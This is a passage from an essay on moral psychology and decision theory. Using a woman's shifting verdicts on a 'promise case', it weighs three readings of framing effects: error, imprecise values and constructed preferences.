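Nobody would accept the mirror image as an account of a real person, but the woman's behavior doesn't rule it out. People reject it because they interpret each other using shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. One is that which fact comes first in a story shouldn't matter. In the promise case, this implies that at least one wording causes the woman to make a mistake, but it doesn't identify which.

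Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if people repeat the same mistake, a model that treats mistakes as random will give the wrong result about what they want. Suppose a survey used only wording B, and that wording B is the misleading one. The woman would keep saying "wrong", and each answer would raise the model's probability that this was her view.

### When the hidden value is a moral fact

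The error reading has another version, in which the hidden value is the truth about whether the act is permissible, and the woman's answers are attempts to report it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue that such attempts often fail. As Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, it runs:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, those intuitions need support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding them.
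2. Where framing affects an intuition, that intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. We should be aware that it does.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

His target is *moral intuitionism*, the view that we can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but disputes the second. She argues that a small framing effect doesn't make a judgment unreliable, any more than an occasional optical illusion makes eyesight unreliable. Reliability depends on how likely the person would have been to reach an incompatible judgment if only the frame had been different. She puts that chance at about 20 percent on average, well below the 45 percent chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong offers as clearly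 too high. She also expects frames to matter less for everyday moral questions, because experimenters tend to use strange dilemmas on which people have no firm opinions.

She conceded that several frames may act on a judgment at once. If five frames each had an independent 20 percent chance of changing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. She knew of no research on how frames combine, so it is unclear how seriously to take this figure.

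Demaree-Cotton's reply does not show that judgments like the woman's are reliable. Her own example of an unreliable judgment is one that 90 percent of people make in one frame and 20 percent in another, the same percentages as in the promise case. The two philosophers therefore agree that such judgments are unreliable but disagree about how common they are.

If the sale is permissible, the woman errs 10 percent of the time under wording A and 80 percent under wording B, an average of 45 percent when the wordings are equally common. If the sale is wrong, she errs 90 percent of the time under A and 20 percent under B, an average of 55 percent. Both averages reach Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold. The diary case also gives these averages, even though wording has no effect there. His argument is a good reason to distrust her verdict in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish a remainder from ordinary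 noise.

These error rates make sense only if there is a fact for her to get wrong. *Epistemicism* is the view that there always is one, even in borderline cases. Philosophers developed it for vague words such as "heap". On this view, some exact number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but nobody can know which. In the promise case, the sale might be wrong if the operation has a 30 percent chance of saving the daughter, but permissible at 31 percent or more (the numbers are invented).

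Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who correctly judges the sale permissible at 31 percent would almost certainly have judged it permissible at 30 percent too, and would have been wrong. Her correct judgment is therefore partly luck, so it doesn't count as knowledge.

Epistemicism is attractive because it preserves ordinary logic, on which the sale is either permissible or not. The usual objection is that nothing seems able to fix the boundary at 31 percent rather than 30. Williamson answers that, for words like "heap", the way people use the word fixes its boundary, but too intricately for anyone to trace. This answer is less convincing for "permissible" if moral facts don't depend on how people talk.

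Epistemicism also removes the main practical advantage of the error reading, which is the hope that better questions will reveal the hidden value. A researcher can hope for this if the value is a person's own preference, but no number of survey wordings will reveal a moral fact close to an unknowable boundary.

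## Second reading: imprecise values, or a moral question with no settled answer

On the imprecision reading, the woman in the promise case cares about her daughter's health and about keeping her word to her father, and both bear on the sale. But her values don't settle exactly how much weight each has against the other, so in some cases she has no hidden answer to report.

### A range of weightings

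Decision theorists describe such a person with a set of *admissible weightings*, which are all the ways she could balance the considerations consistently with her values. She prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher on every weighting in the set. If it ranks higher on some and lower on others, her preferences are incomplete.

Suppose that only two considerations matter in the promise case. The benefit of the operation counts in favor of selling the house, and the broken promise counts against it. Let w be the weight she gives to the operation, which leaves 1 − w for the promise. Then:

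balance in favor of selling = w × (benefit of the operation) − (1 − w) × (badness of breaking the promise)

Let both considerations have size 1, and suppose her values require only that w lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The balance can then be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and her values don't settle whether to sell. The table shows what happens if the operation's benefit changes while the promise stays the same:

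| Benefit of the operation | Balance at w = 0.4 | Balance at w = 0.6 | Do her values settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.04 | Yes, against selling |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | No |
| 1.1 | −0.16 | 0.26 | No |
| 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 | Yes, in favor of selling |

If the operation's chance of success rises from 50 to 55 percent, its benefit grows by 10 percent and the case stays open. If the chance rises to 80 percent, the benefit grows by 60 percent and she should sell on every admissible weighting. Selling is better once the benefit is more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the badness of breaking the promise, and keeping the house is better once the benefit is less than about two-thirds of that badness. Her values therefore settle many cases, but not those between these two thresholds.

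The gap also widens as the stakes rise. If both considerations double in size, the balance ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so an improvement big enough to settle the smaller trade-off may not settle the larger one.

A gap in values is different from a lack of information. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, distinguish imprecise beliefs from imprecise tastes. In their example, someone can't choose between two insurance policies, either because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill or because she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to bear. The woman in the promise case might be unsure whether the operation will work. A surgeon could help her with that, but not with deciding how much weight to give each consideration.

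Researchers sometimes use the same mathematics to describe their own ignorance of a person's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review methods in which one option counts as "necessarily preferred" to another when it comes out ahead in every model consistent with what the person has said. As the person answers more questions, the set of models shrinks, perhaps to a single one. The imprecision reading implies that for some people the set would never shrink to a single model, however many questions they answered.

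People can also have gaps in their preferences without a range of weights. Cailloux and Destercke describe a rule under which one option beats another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and isn't worse by two points or more on any of them. If one option scores 0, 0 and 2 and another scores 1, 1 and 0, neither beats the other, although the rule is precise. The first does better on only one criterion, and the second is two points worse on the third. A person might think about promises in this way if she believes that a promise to a dying man is too serious for other considerations to override, but isn't enough by itself to make keeping the house the better choice.

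### How a frame can pick a weighting

A frame can change the answer in an open case by drawing attention to one consideration. Suppose wording A, which opens with the operation, leads the woman to use a weight of 0.58, and wording B, which opens with the promise, leads her to use 0.45. For simplicity, say she calls the sale permissible when the balance is positive and wrong when it is negative. She will say "permissible" under A, where the balance is 0.16, and "wrong" under B, where it is −0.10. Both weights are admissible, so neither answer misreports her values.

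Some evidence suggests that the way a question is asked can change the weights people use. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and colleagues on two programs for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programs, 48 percent picked the full cleanup. Another 170 people stated what value on one criterion would make the programs equally good, and the researchers inferred from their answers that only 12 percent preferred the full cleanup. Tversky and colleagues had predicted this difference because they expected people to give more weight to the most prominent consideration, here pollution, when choosing than when matching. Changing the type of question is a larger change than rewording it, but the weights could also shift when a story opens with one consideration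 and not the other.

This explanation does not cover every flip. If the operation's benefit were twice the badness of breaking the promise, selling would be better on every admissible weighting. If some wording still led the woman to call the sale wrong, she would be mistaken by the standard of her own values. She would also be mistaken if, with the same weight and nothing else changed, she approved of the sale when the operation had a 50 percent chance of success but not when it had a 55 percent chance. In the diary case, she changes her answer even though the wording stays the same, so the explanation would work only if something else, such as her mood, changed the weight.

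These limits can be tested only if researchers can estimate the range separately from the flips. Otherwise they could explain any flip by widening the range.

The random-preference model, in which a person's priorities vary from one answer to the next, can produce exactly the same answers as a frame or mood that shifts her priorities within an admissible range. Defenders of the error reading say that one set of priorities is really hers, and that answers based on any other set are errors. On the imprecision reading, no admissible set is more truly hers than the others.

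Cailloux and Destercke decide the matter by definition. They say that a person prefers one option to another only if she is intuitively attracted to it, and the attraction persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in context. On this definition, every judgment that still changes with wording or order reflects an incomplete preference. One objection is that people have complete preferences and report them with random noise. They answer that framing shifts responses systematically. But a hidden value plus a fixed bias for each wording would also produce systematic shifts. Their definition is a reasonable way to describe what people do, but we can't use it to determine whether something more definite lies behind that behavior.

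### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have a well-known argument that some options are not better, worse or equally good. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, illustrate it with a choice of careers, adapted from an example by Joseph Raz:

1. Being a lawyer is neither better nor worse than being an artist.
2. Being a lawyer with two extra days of holiday is neither better nor worse than being an artist.
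3. Being a lawyer with two extra days of holiday is better than being a lawyer without them.

So the careers of lawyer and artist aren't equally good. If they were, anything better than the lawyer's career would also be better than the artist's, and the second and third statements would contradict each other. The promise case has the same structure, because a 10 percent improvement in the operation's prospects leaves the question as open as before. A *small-improvement test* applies this reasoning to a person's answers by making one of two apparently tied options slightly better and asking again.

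Raz concludes that the careers are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Ruth Chang believes that a fourth relation, *parity*, can hold instead. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares Mozart's creativity with that of a terrible sculptor. Mozart is plainly better, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither is better and they aren't equal, she says, they are on a par. Her critics reply that this looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which the premise that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

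John Broome's alternative, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), is that "better than" is vague, so that in hard cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. His main premise, the *collapsing principle*, is that if it is false that the artist's career is better, and not false that the lawyer's is, then the lawyer's is better. Imagine a series of lawyers' careers that get gradually better, each compared with the same artist's career. If there were a zone in the middle where it was false that either was better, we would expect some unclear cases at its upper edge, where the artist's career is definitely not better and the lawyer's might be. But by the collapsing principle, the lawyer's career would then be better, and those cases wouldn't be unclear. So a zone of incomparability would need perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds that hard to believe, and concludes that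 the whole zone is vague.

In 2008, Nicolas Espinoza used vagueness to criticize the small-improvement argument. Someone who says that neither career is better may have noticed only that neither is *clearly* better, and the argument doesn't distinguish between these judgments. Johan Gustafsson and Espinoza added another objection in *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010). They accept that we may have reasons to believe each premise individually, but argue that these reasons conflict, so they don't support all the premises together. In the career example, if the careers seem evenly matched, that is some reason to accept the first premise, but also a reason to expect two extra days of holiday to tip the balance, which the second premise denies. In a later article, Gustafsson agrees that the comparisons may be indeterminate but rejects Broome's collapsing principle and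 offers a counterexample.

The set of admissible weightings is compatible with all of these accounts. For Raz, "selling is better" is false unless selling comes out ahead on every weighting, so when the weightings give different results, it is false that selling is better, worse or equal. If "better" is vague, as Broome thinks, each weighting is one way of making the word precise. On a standard treatment of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every way of making it precise. "Selling is better, worse or equal" is then true, because it holds on every weighting, although none of its three parts is true. Włodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two options are on a par if a person may reasonably prefer either one. The weightings then represent the reasonable preferences. A survey of people's answers is unlikely to separate these views, because the same cases are hard on all of them.

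### Do people's answers fit?

Most of this debate relied on philosophers' own reactions to examples until Messerli and Reuter tested them on other people. They asked 99 people to compare successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and 97 others to compare careers at two similar law firms. Of the people who first said neither career was better, 78.6 percent in the lawyer-artist group said so again after the law career gained two days of holiday. Only 9.8 percent did so in the law-firm group, where most people now chose the firm with more holiday. A second study found a similar but weaker pattern when people compared going out with friends and doing sports, or two fitness clubs.

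The lawyer-artist result is good evidence that people don't treat every choice without a clear winner as an exact tie. But only about a fifth of the group accepted all three premises. Of the 99 people, 42 said at first that neither career was better. Of these, 33 (78.6 percent) still said so when the law career came with more holiday, and 20 of those 33 also said that the extra holiday made the law career better.

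In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) had 151 people each name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they couldn't rank, and then consider a 5 percent discount on one of them. They asked those who still couldn't rank the two whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. Six of 21 said yes for drinks, 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses of study. But when Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only this last question, 85 to 91 percent said yes in each category. The order of the questions probably explains some of this difference, because people who have just answered "neither better nor worse" twice may simply repeat it. A test meant to reveal unstable judgments can therefore create an order effect, so researchers should ask whether the discounted option beats the same option at full price separately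 or at another time.

Reuter and Messerli also tested the idea that people are willing to toss a coin between equally good options but not between options they can't compare. They found no difference. Most people thought it appropriate to let a coin decide even in hard cases, so a willingness to toss one doesn't show that the options are tied.

The full small-improvement pattern rules out an exact tie that the person can recognize, but not a preference she can't identify. Suppose a woman does prefer one career but can't tell which, and thinks the difference between them might be worth up to a month of holiday either way. Adding two days of holiday to one career won't settle her doubts. Messerli and Reuter find it implausible that most people would still fail to recognize their preference once one option had improved. That reply works only if the improvement is large compared with people's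 uncertainty about what they prefer.

In a third study, Messerli and Reuter asked 71 people who ranked neither a lawyer's nor an architect's career higher how many extra days of holiday in one career would make them choose it. The average was about nine. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing only for the holidays, so those who valued holidays more would ask for fewer days. They found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.07) and concluded that people find the careers roughly comparable. This conclusion is doubtful. If people have a range of admissible weightings, those who value holidays more should also need fewer days to get past the range, so the same correlation should appear. It may be absent only because rating the importance of holidays is a poor way to measure what one day is worth to someone. The answer scale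 also ran from 0 to 21 days, so participants could not answer that no number would be enough.

### When people can say they don't know

Economists have tried to measure imprecision more directly by letting people say they can't decide. These answers are called *indecision reports*.

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, gave people tables that compared a lottery with a rising series of guaranteed sums. For each sum, people could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. The sums someone marked "not sure" form her *imprecision interval*. For a lottery that pays £35 or £17, for example, she might be unsure about every sum from £23.50 to £26.50. Researchers can use this method to estimate the range without relying on flips.

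The analysis covered 79 people and 33 lotteries. For the average lottery, 87 percent of people reported some imprecision. The intervals became steadily wider as a lottery's two prizes moved apart with the same average payout. The average width was £1.00 for a 40 percent chance of £18 and otherwise £14, and £6.55 for a 40 percent chance of £30 and otherwise £6. The intervals did not systematically shrink or grow when people valued the same lottery again. People could have reported intervals just to please the experimenters, since accurate reports earned them nothing, but that would not easily explain such a regular pattern.

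Cubitt and colleagues also asked whether imprecision causes some familiar violations of the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, many people prefer a certain £22.50 to an 80 percent chance of £30, but prefer a 20 percent chance of £30 to a 25 percent chance of £22.50. On the standard theory, dividing both chances by four should make no difference. Wide intervals were associated with more variable valuations of the same lottery, but had little connection with these violations. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that imprecision is real but isn't the main cause of the violations they studied. They didn't study framing effects, but their result is a reason not to assume that imprecision explains why a frame changes people's answers just because their values are imprecise. A person could have imprecise values and also be biased by wording.

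Nielsen and Rigotti tried to give people a reason to report indecision honestly. They asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank one gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know. An algorithm used the rankings to predict what each person would choose in a new comparison, and people whose bonus was based on these answers got the gamble it chose for them. The algorithm ignored "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to give one when a guess might make the prediction less accurate.

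Thirty-nine percent of people said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. They didn't seem to use it to report a tie. When people compared a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two equally and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. People tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart. A range of weightings predicts this, because the gap between the values they give grows with the size of the trade-off. Someone who believes in hidden values could reply that people perceive value less accurately when options are very different.

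Imprecise tastes seem to account for most of this indecision. People who were certain how likely the word was to be a verb reported being undecided nearly as often as people who weren't (36 against 43 percent), and 37 percent of those given the exact odds were still undecided. But "I don't know" can also reflect missing information. In a separate test, half the participants gave that answer when complicated formulas with unknown amounts replaced some payoffs. A researcher who offers "I cannot decide" in a moral survey will need to find out whether people lack facts or have no view on how much the facts matter.

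Everyone also compared the same gambles without the "I don't know" and "equal" options. Fourteen percent of the time, people reversed a preference they had stated when those options were available, and 95 percent did so at least once. The reversals were concentrated on the questions where other people said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people have gaps in their preferences that they aren't aware of. The error reading also predicts this pattern, because people should make more slips and feel more doubt when a question is close.

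Two experiments with riskless options, such as ordinary goods, point in the same direction. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let some people pay a small cost to put off a choice between real goods. When these people did choose, they were generally more consistent than people who had to choose every time, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than the standard model of rational choice. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let people select several options at once, which helps to separate indifference from indecision. In the paper's 2025 revision, models with stable preferences fit nearly 60 percent of participants well, and models with incomplete preferences were the best fit for 22 percent of all participants.

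Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) criticize these methods in *Difficult Decisions*. People may put off a choice because they want to keep their options open or expect to learn more. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, someone who would have liked to let chance decide had no way to teach the algorithm that preference.

None of these experiments used moral cases. Messerli and Reuter asked about careers, leisure, drinks, events and courses of study, and the economists used money, lotteries or goods. So the figure of 39 percent doesn't measure how many people have gaps in their moral values. Gaps might be more common in moral cases, because a father's trust and a daughter's health have no common unit, whereas lottery prizes are all in dollars. Some people, though, follow firm moral rules that settle a case without any weighing. The experiments make it reasonable to take seriously the idea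 that ordinary people have incomplete preferences, but researchers would have to run similar experiments on moral dilemmas to learn how common such preferences are in moral cases.

### From unsettled judgments to unsettled morality

If researchers ran those experiments and found that nearly everyone's values leave the promise case open, they would need another premise to conclude that morality leaves it open too.

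An experiment by Halevy and colleagues illustrates the gap in the argument. They showed people two shapes and offered bets on which was larger. Everyone wanted to win the money, so tastes weren't in question, but some shapes were hard to compare. People could say how good a lottery would have to be to match each bet, or give a range. They could also let chance choose between the bets. Some people's answers didn't fit even very flexible models of complete preferences, which suggests that they couldn't rank the bets. But whether one shape was larger didn't depend on their answers, and careful measurement would have settled it.

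A *moral realist* in the robust sense believes that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist can treat careful people's failure to reach a settled view about the sale as evidence that there is no moral fact about it, but only by assuming that they would be able to detect such a fact if there were one. A judgment that changes with the order of two sentences is poor evidence of that ability. The more judgments about a case depend on how it is framed, the less reason a realist has to treat people's indecision about it as evidence about morality itself.

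Realists can still have other reasons to believe in moral indeterminacy. One is the usual objection to epistemicism, that a single percentage point in the operation's chance of success can't plausibly turn a wrong sale into a permissible one. This objection relies on people's confident judgments about the sale when success is almost impossible or almost certain, and it would be just as strong if framing affected no one.

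A realist who accepts indeterminacy also has to explain where it comes from. For "heap", the natural explanation is that speakers never decided exactly how many grains the word requires. Miriam Schoenfield argues in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016) that a robust realist can't give this explanation for "permissible". Realists usually want to say that two communities that apply the word differently are disagreeing about one thing, rather than talking about different things. But then small changes in how people use the word don't change its meaning, so loose usage can't be the source of the indeterminacy. She concludes that the vagueness would have to be in the moral facts themselves.

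Rohan Sud replies in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (2019) that realists can still locate moral vagueness in language. He thinks Schoenfield's case against one version of that view wrongly assumes that facts about how people use moral words could settle borderline moral questions. The dispute determines what the experiments would have to measure. If Schoenfield is right, no survey of speakers bears directly on the question. If Sud is right, the experiments would have to test whether the meaning of "permissible" leaves open whether the sale is permissible. One woman's changing answers are weak evidence that it does, since people who understand a word well can hesitate over clear cases.

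It is much easier to draw conclusions about morality from people's judgments if moral truth depends on their attitudes. Suppose an act is permissible for someone if she would approve of it, given her values, after full information and careful reflection. If her admissible weights would still run from 0.4 to 0.6 at that point, there is no fact about whether the sale is permissible for her.

The argument now needs the premise that the gap would survive reflection, and the experiments don't establish it. If reflection narrowed her range to between 0.52 and 0.6, the balance would be positive throughout that range and the sale would be permissible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that a forced pause didn't reduce order effects, but pausing during a questionnaire is very different from reflecting carefully with full information. Reflection could also widen her range if she realized she had never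 had a good reason to be so sure.

A theory of this kind also has to specify whose values count. If, after reflection, half the population would firmly approve of the sale and the other half would firmly condemn it, nobody's values have a gap. The question would then have a definite answer for each person if moral truth is relative to each person. If moral truth instead requires agreement, there might be no answer, but the reason would be that people disagree, which researchers could discover without finding a single remainder.

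*Expressivism* also connects morality to attitudes, but it holds that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude toward it, such as a plan not to do it, rather than describing her own or anyone else's attitudes. This makes it important to distinguish several states of mind that a survey could easily confuse. A woman who thinks that selling and keeping the house are both fine has made up her mind, unlike a woman who can't decide whether selling is fine. James Dreier pointed out in 2006 that expressivists need a way to tell indifference from indecision, because neither comes with a plan to choose one option over the other. A woman who thinks that the question has no answer seems to be in a third state, since people are often undecided about questions that they believe have answers.

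John MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* (2016) suggests how an expressivist might bring the last two closer together. It extends Allan Gibbard's expressivism to vague words such as "tall", and treats vagueness as indecision about where to draw the line. If "permissible" works the same way, regarding the sale as a borderline case means being undecided, in a practical way, about where permissibility ends. A lasting remainder in the woman's judgments might then be what it is for *her* to regard the case as borderline.

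It still wouldn't follow that the case *is* borderline. On an expressivist view, anyone who calls it borderline is expressing her own attitude, and the woman's indecision doesn't commit anyone else to that attitude. Someone who has thought about the sale and approves of it can accept everything the researchers report about the woman and consistently say that the sale is permissible.

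## Third reading: no preference beneath the answers

On the construction reading, the woman in the promise case had no view of the sale until a researcher asked her. Each time she was asked, she worked out an answer from whatever the wording brought to mind.

### Whether there is anything to elicit

In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have fairly well-defined opinions that careful questioning can bring out. Fischhoff returned to the subject in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). One of his examples is a survey that asked people what they would have paid to get rid of a single bout of tiredness in the past month. Most people can produce a figure, but few are likely to have had one before the interviewer asked.

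Fischhoff described two extremes. People might have *articulated values*, a ready view on almost any question, or only a few *basic values*, such as caring about their families, from which they have to infer everything more specific. He thought where people fall between these extremes depends on the question. A ready view is more likely when the subject is familiar, when people have lived with the consequences, and when their social roles don't conflict. The promise case fits none of these conditions well. Few people have sold a house to pay for an operation, and the story sets the seller's duties as a father against his duties as a son.

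Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews the experiments that persuaded many psychologists. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one:

- *Safe bet:* an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24.
- *Long shot:* a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the lowest price at which people would sell each bet, people set a higher price on the long shot about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the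 odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried hard to eliminate the reversals. They listed thirteen ways the reversals might be an artifact, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but still found them. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have helped people discover what they really preferred, as defenders of the error reading can say, but people who lose money whenever they are inconsistent also have a good reason to adopt some consistent rule, whether or not it matches an earlier preference.

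### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed how consistent answers could arise without an earlier preference. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

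Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. The starting point is arbitrary, but later answers are consistent with earlier ones, so together the answers look as if they came from a stable preference.

They found the same pattern when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. In one experiment, students heard three different noises and were asked after each whether they would, hypothetically, hear it again for a given amount. The amounts were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising order for some students and falling order for others. After the third noise, both groups had seen all three amounts, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63. The first amount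 affected their answers more than the latest one. If moral judgments behave like this, the opening case in a survey could affect every judgment after it.

Trading didn't remove the effect either. When groups of six to eight students bid against one another to be paid for hearing the noise, the bids within each group grew closer together, but groups that had started from different amounts did not converge. Someone who studied only one group might think the bidding had shown the value of avoiding the noise.

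Later experiments suggest that arbitrary numbers usually affect prices less than the threefold difference in keyboard prices implies. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much smaller effect, which they could not distinguish from chance.

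### What an imprecise preference rules out

Ariely and colleagues' explanation of their results sounds a lot like the imprecision reading. They suggest that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. She will always buy below the range and never above it. An arbitrary number can tip her decision only when the price is inside the range, and she then treats that decision as a precedent.

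On this account, she had no exact price in mind, but her values ruled out most prices. On the strong form of the construction reading, she lacked even those values. If her range is real, no anchor should get her to pay $200 for the ordinary wine, whereas a sufficiently persuasive question might if she has no underlying preference. Similarly, if the woman in the promise case has a set of admissible weightings, no fair description of the sale should lead her to approve of it when the operation would barely benefit the daughter.

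The social security experiment can't show which account is right, because each student saw only one number. The averages of $56 in one group and $16 in another don't show whether any student's price fell outside the range she would have accepted beforehand.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, makes the stronger claim that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one study, students who had first considered paying to hear a professor read poetry were more willing to attend for free than students who had first considered being paid to attend. This is more troubling than uncertainty about a price, because it leaves open whether the experience is worth having at all. It still doesn't prove the strong form of the construction reading, because the students could have had imprecise values. A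 range from minus $5 to plus $5, for example, would leave open whether the poetry reading is a treat or a chore, but would still rule out $100 in either direction.

Most people who defend constructed preferences don't hold the strong form. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that people's orderings may be only partial because their goals have no common measure. That view is close to the imprecision reading. In *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), Hoeffler and Ariely placed most researchers between the two extremes, in the view that people construct preferences mainly about things that are new to them. If Fischhoff is right that people infer specific answers from basic values, those values must also limit which answers they can sensibly reach. This reading and the imprecision reading then differ over how tight the limits are, and over whether it makes sense to call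 the basic values a preference about the particular case.

### The same dispute about political opinions

Political scientists began arguing about this in the 1960s. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews, especially on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. But their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well.

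Converse concluded that two kinds of people had answered the power and housing question. Under a fifth, by his estimate, had firm opinions, and the rest answered as if they were tossing a coin. He called the second group's answers *non-attitudes*.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the same data fit the error reading. If everyone has a fixed opinion but reports it with error, the 1956 answers will predict the 1958 and 1960 answers equally well. When Achen corrected for such error, the underlying opinions looked very stable. He also found that education and interest in politics did little to predict who answered erratically, so he blamed vague questions more than ignorant respondents.

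An invented example shows why the dispute was so hard to settle. Suppose that 40 percent of people have firm opinions on a yes-or-no question, split evenly between yes and no, and the other 60 percent answer by tossing a coin. In a second population, everyone has a real opinion, also evenly split, but reports it correctly 81.6 percent of the time.

| Gives the same answer in | Firm opinions and coin-tossers | Everyone has an opinion but reports it with error |
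|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 rounds | 70% | 70% |
| All of 3 rounds | 55% | 55% |
| All of 10 rounds | 40% | 13% |

With the three rounds Converse had, the two populations look identical. By the tenth round they are easy to tell apart, because the people with firm opinions still haven't changed their answers.

The results of moral experiments with many repeats don't fit Converse's two groups well. In the kidney studies, most people changed an answer at least once, and in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's work, most of those who reversed did so on only one dilemma. But these results are compatible with a version of Converse's idea in which a person has firm views about some cases and none about others.

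Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed a third account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They dropped the assumption that most people have opinions as specific as a typical survey question. Instead, they assumed that most people feel conflicted about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. They call any reason that might lead someone to favor one side a *consideration*.

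Here is how this could produce the two patterns in the woman's answers (again, the numbers are invented). Suppose she knows five considerations in favor of selling the house and five against. Each time, three come to mind, and she goes with the majority. If they arrive at random, she will say "permissible" half the time, much like her answers to the diary case. Now suppose wording A guarantees that one of the three favors selling. She will say "wrong" only if the other two both oppose it, and the chance of that is:

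5/9 × 4/8 = 28 percent

So she says "permissible" 72 percent of the time under wording A and, likewise, 28 percent of the time under a wording B that guarantees she recalls a consideration against selling. Making one consideration easier to recall produces a clear remainder, even though she knows the same considerations throughout. But if she knew nine considerations in favor and only one against, wording B would make no difference, because the other two she recalled would always be in favor and form a majority.

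On this account, a respondent makes up her answer when asked, but she makes it from material she already had, which limits how far the question can shape it. The evidence from political surveys is mixed. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) ran tests on a 1989 survey and found that changing the frame altered the pattern of support in two of four issue areas. Supplying a frame made answers only modestly more stable. Zaller conceded in a later retrospective that his model overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape.

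Newer evidence also supports Achen's side. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue, and the averages were much more stable than the individual answers. This suggests that people have steady general leanings on subjects like economic policy. It doesn't show that they have a steady view on any single question, which a moral label requires.

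### Moral verdicts that change with the task

The closest moral parallel to the casino experiment is the reversal between separate and side-by-side ratings in *Moral preference reversals*. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), a conference poster by the same researchers, gives detailed figures from an overlapping set of studies. When people rated the acts separately, killing one person directly to save 100 averaged 0.13 and killing one indirectly to save five averaged 1.32, where higher numbers mean more morally right. When people rated them side by side, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. The change is statistically reliable, but the side-by-side averages are close to a tie.

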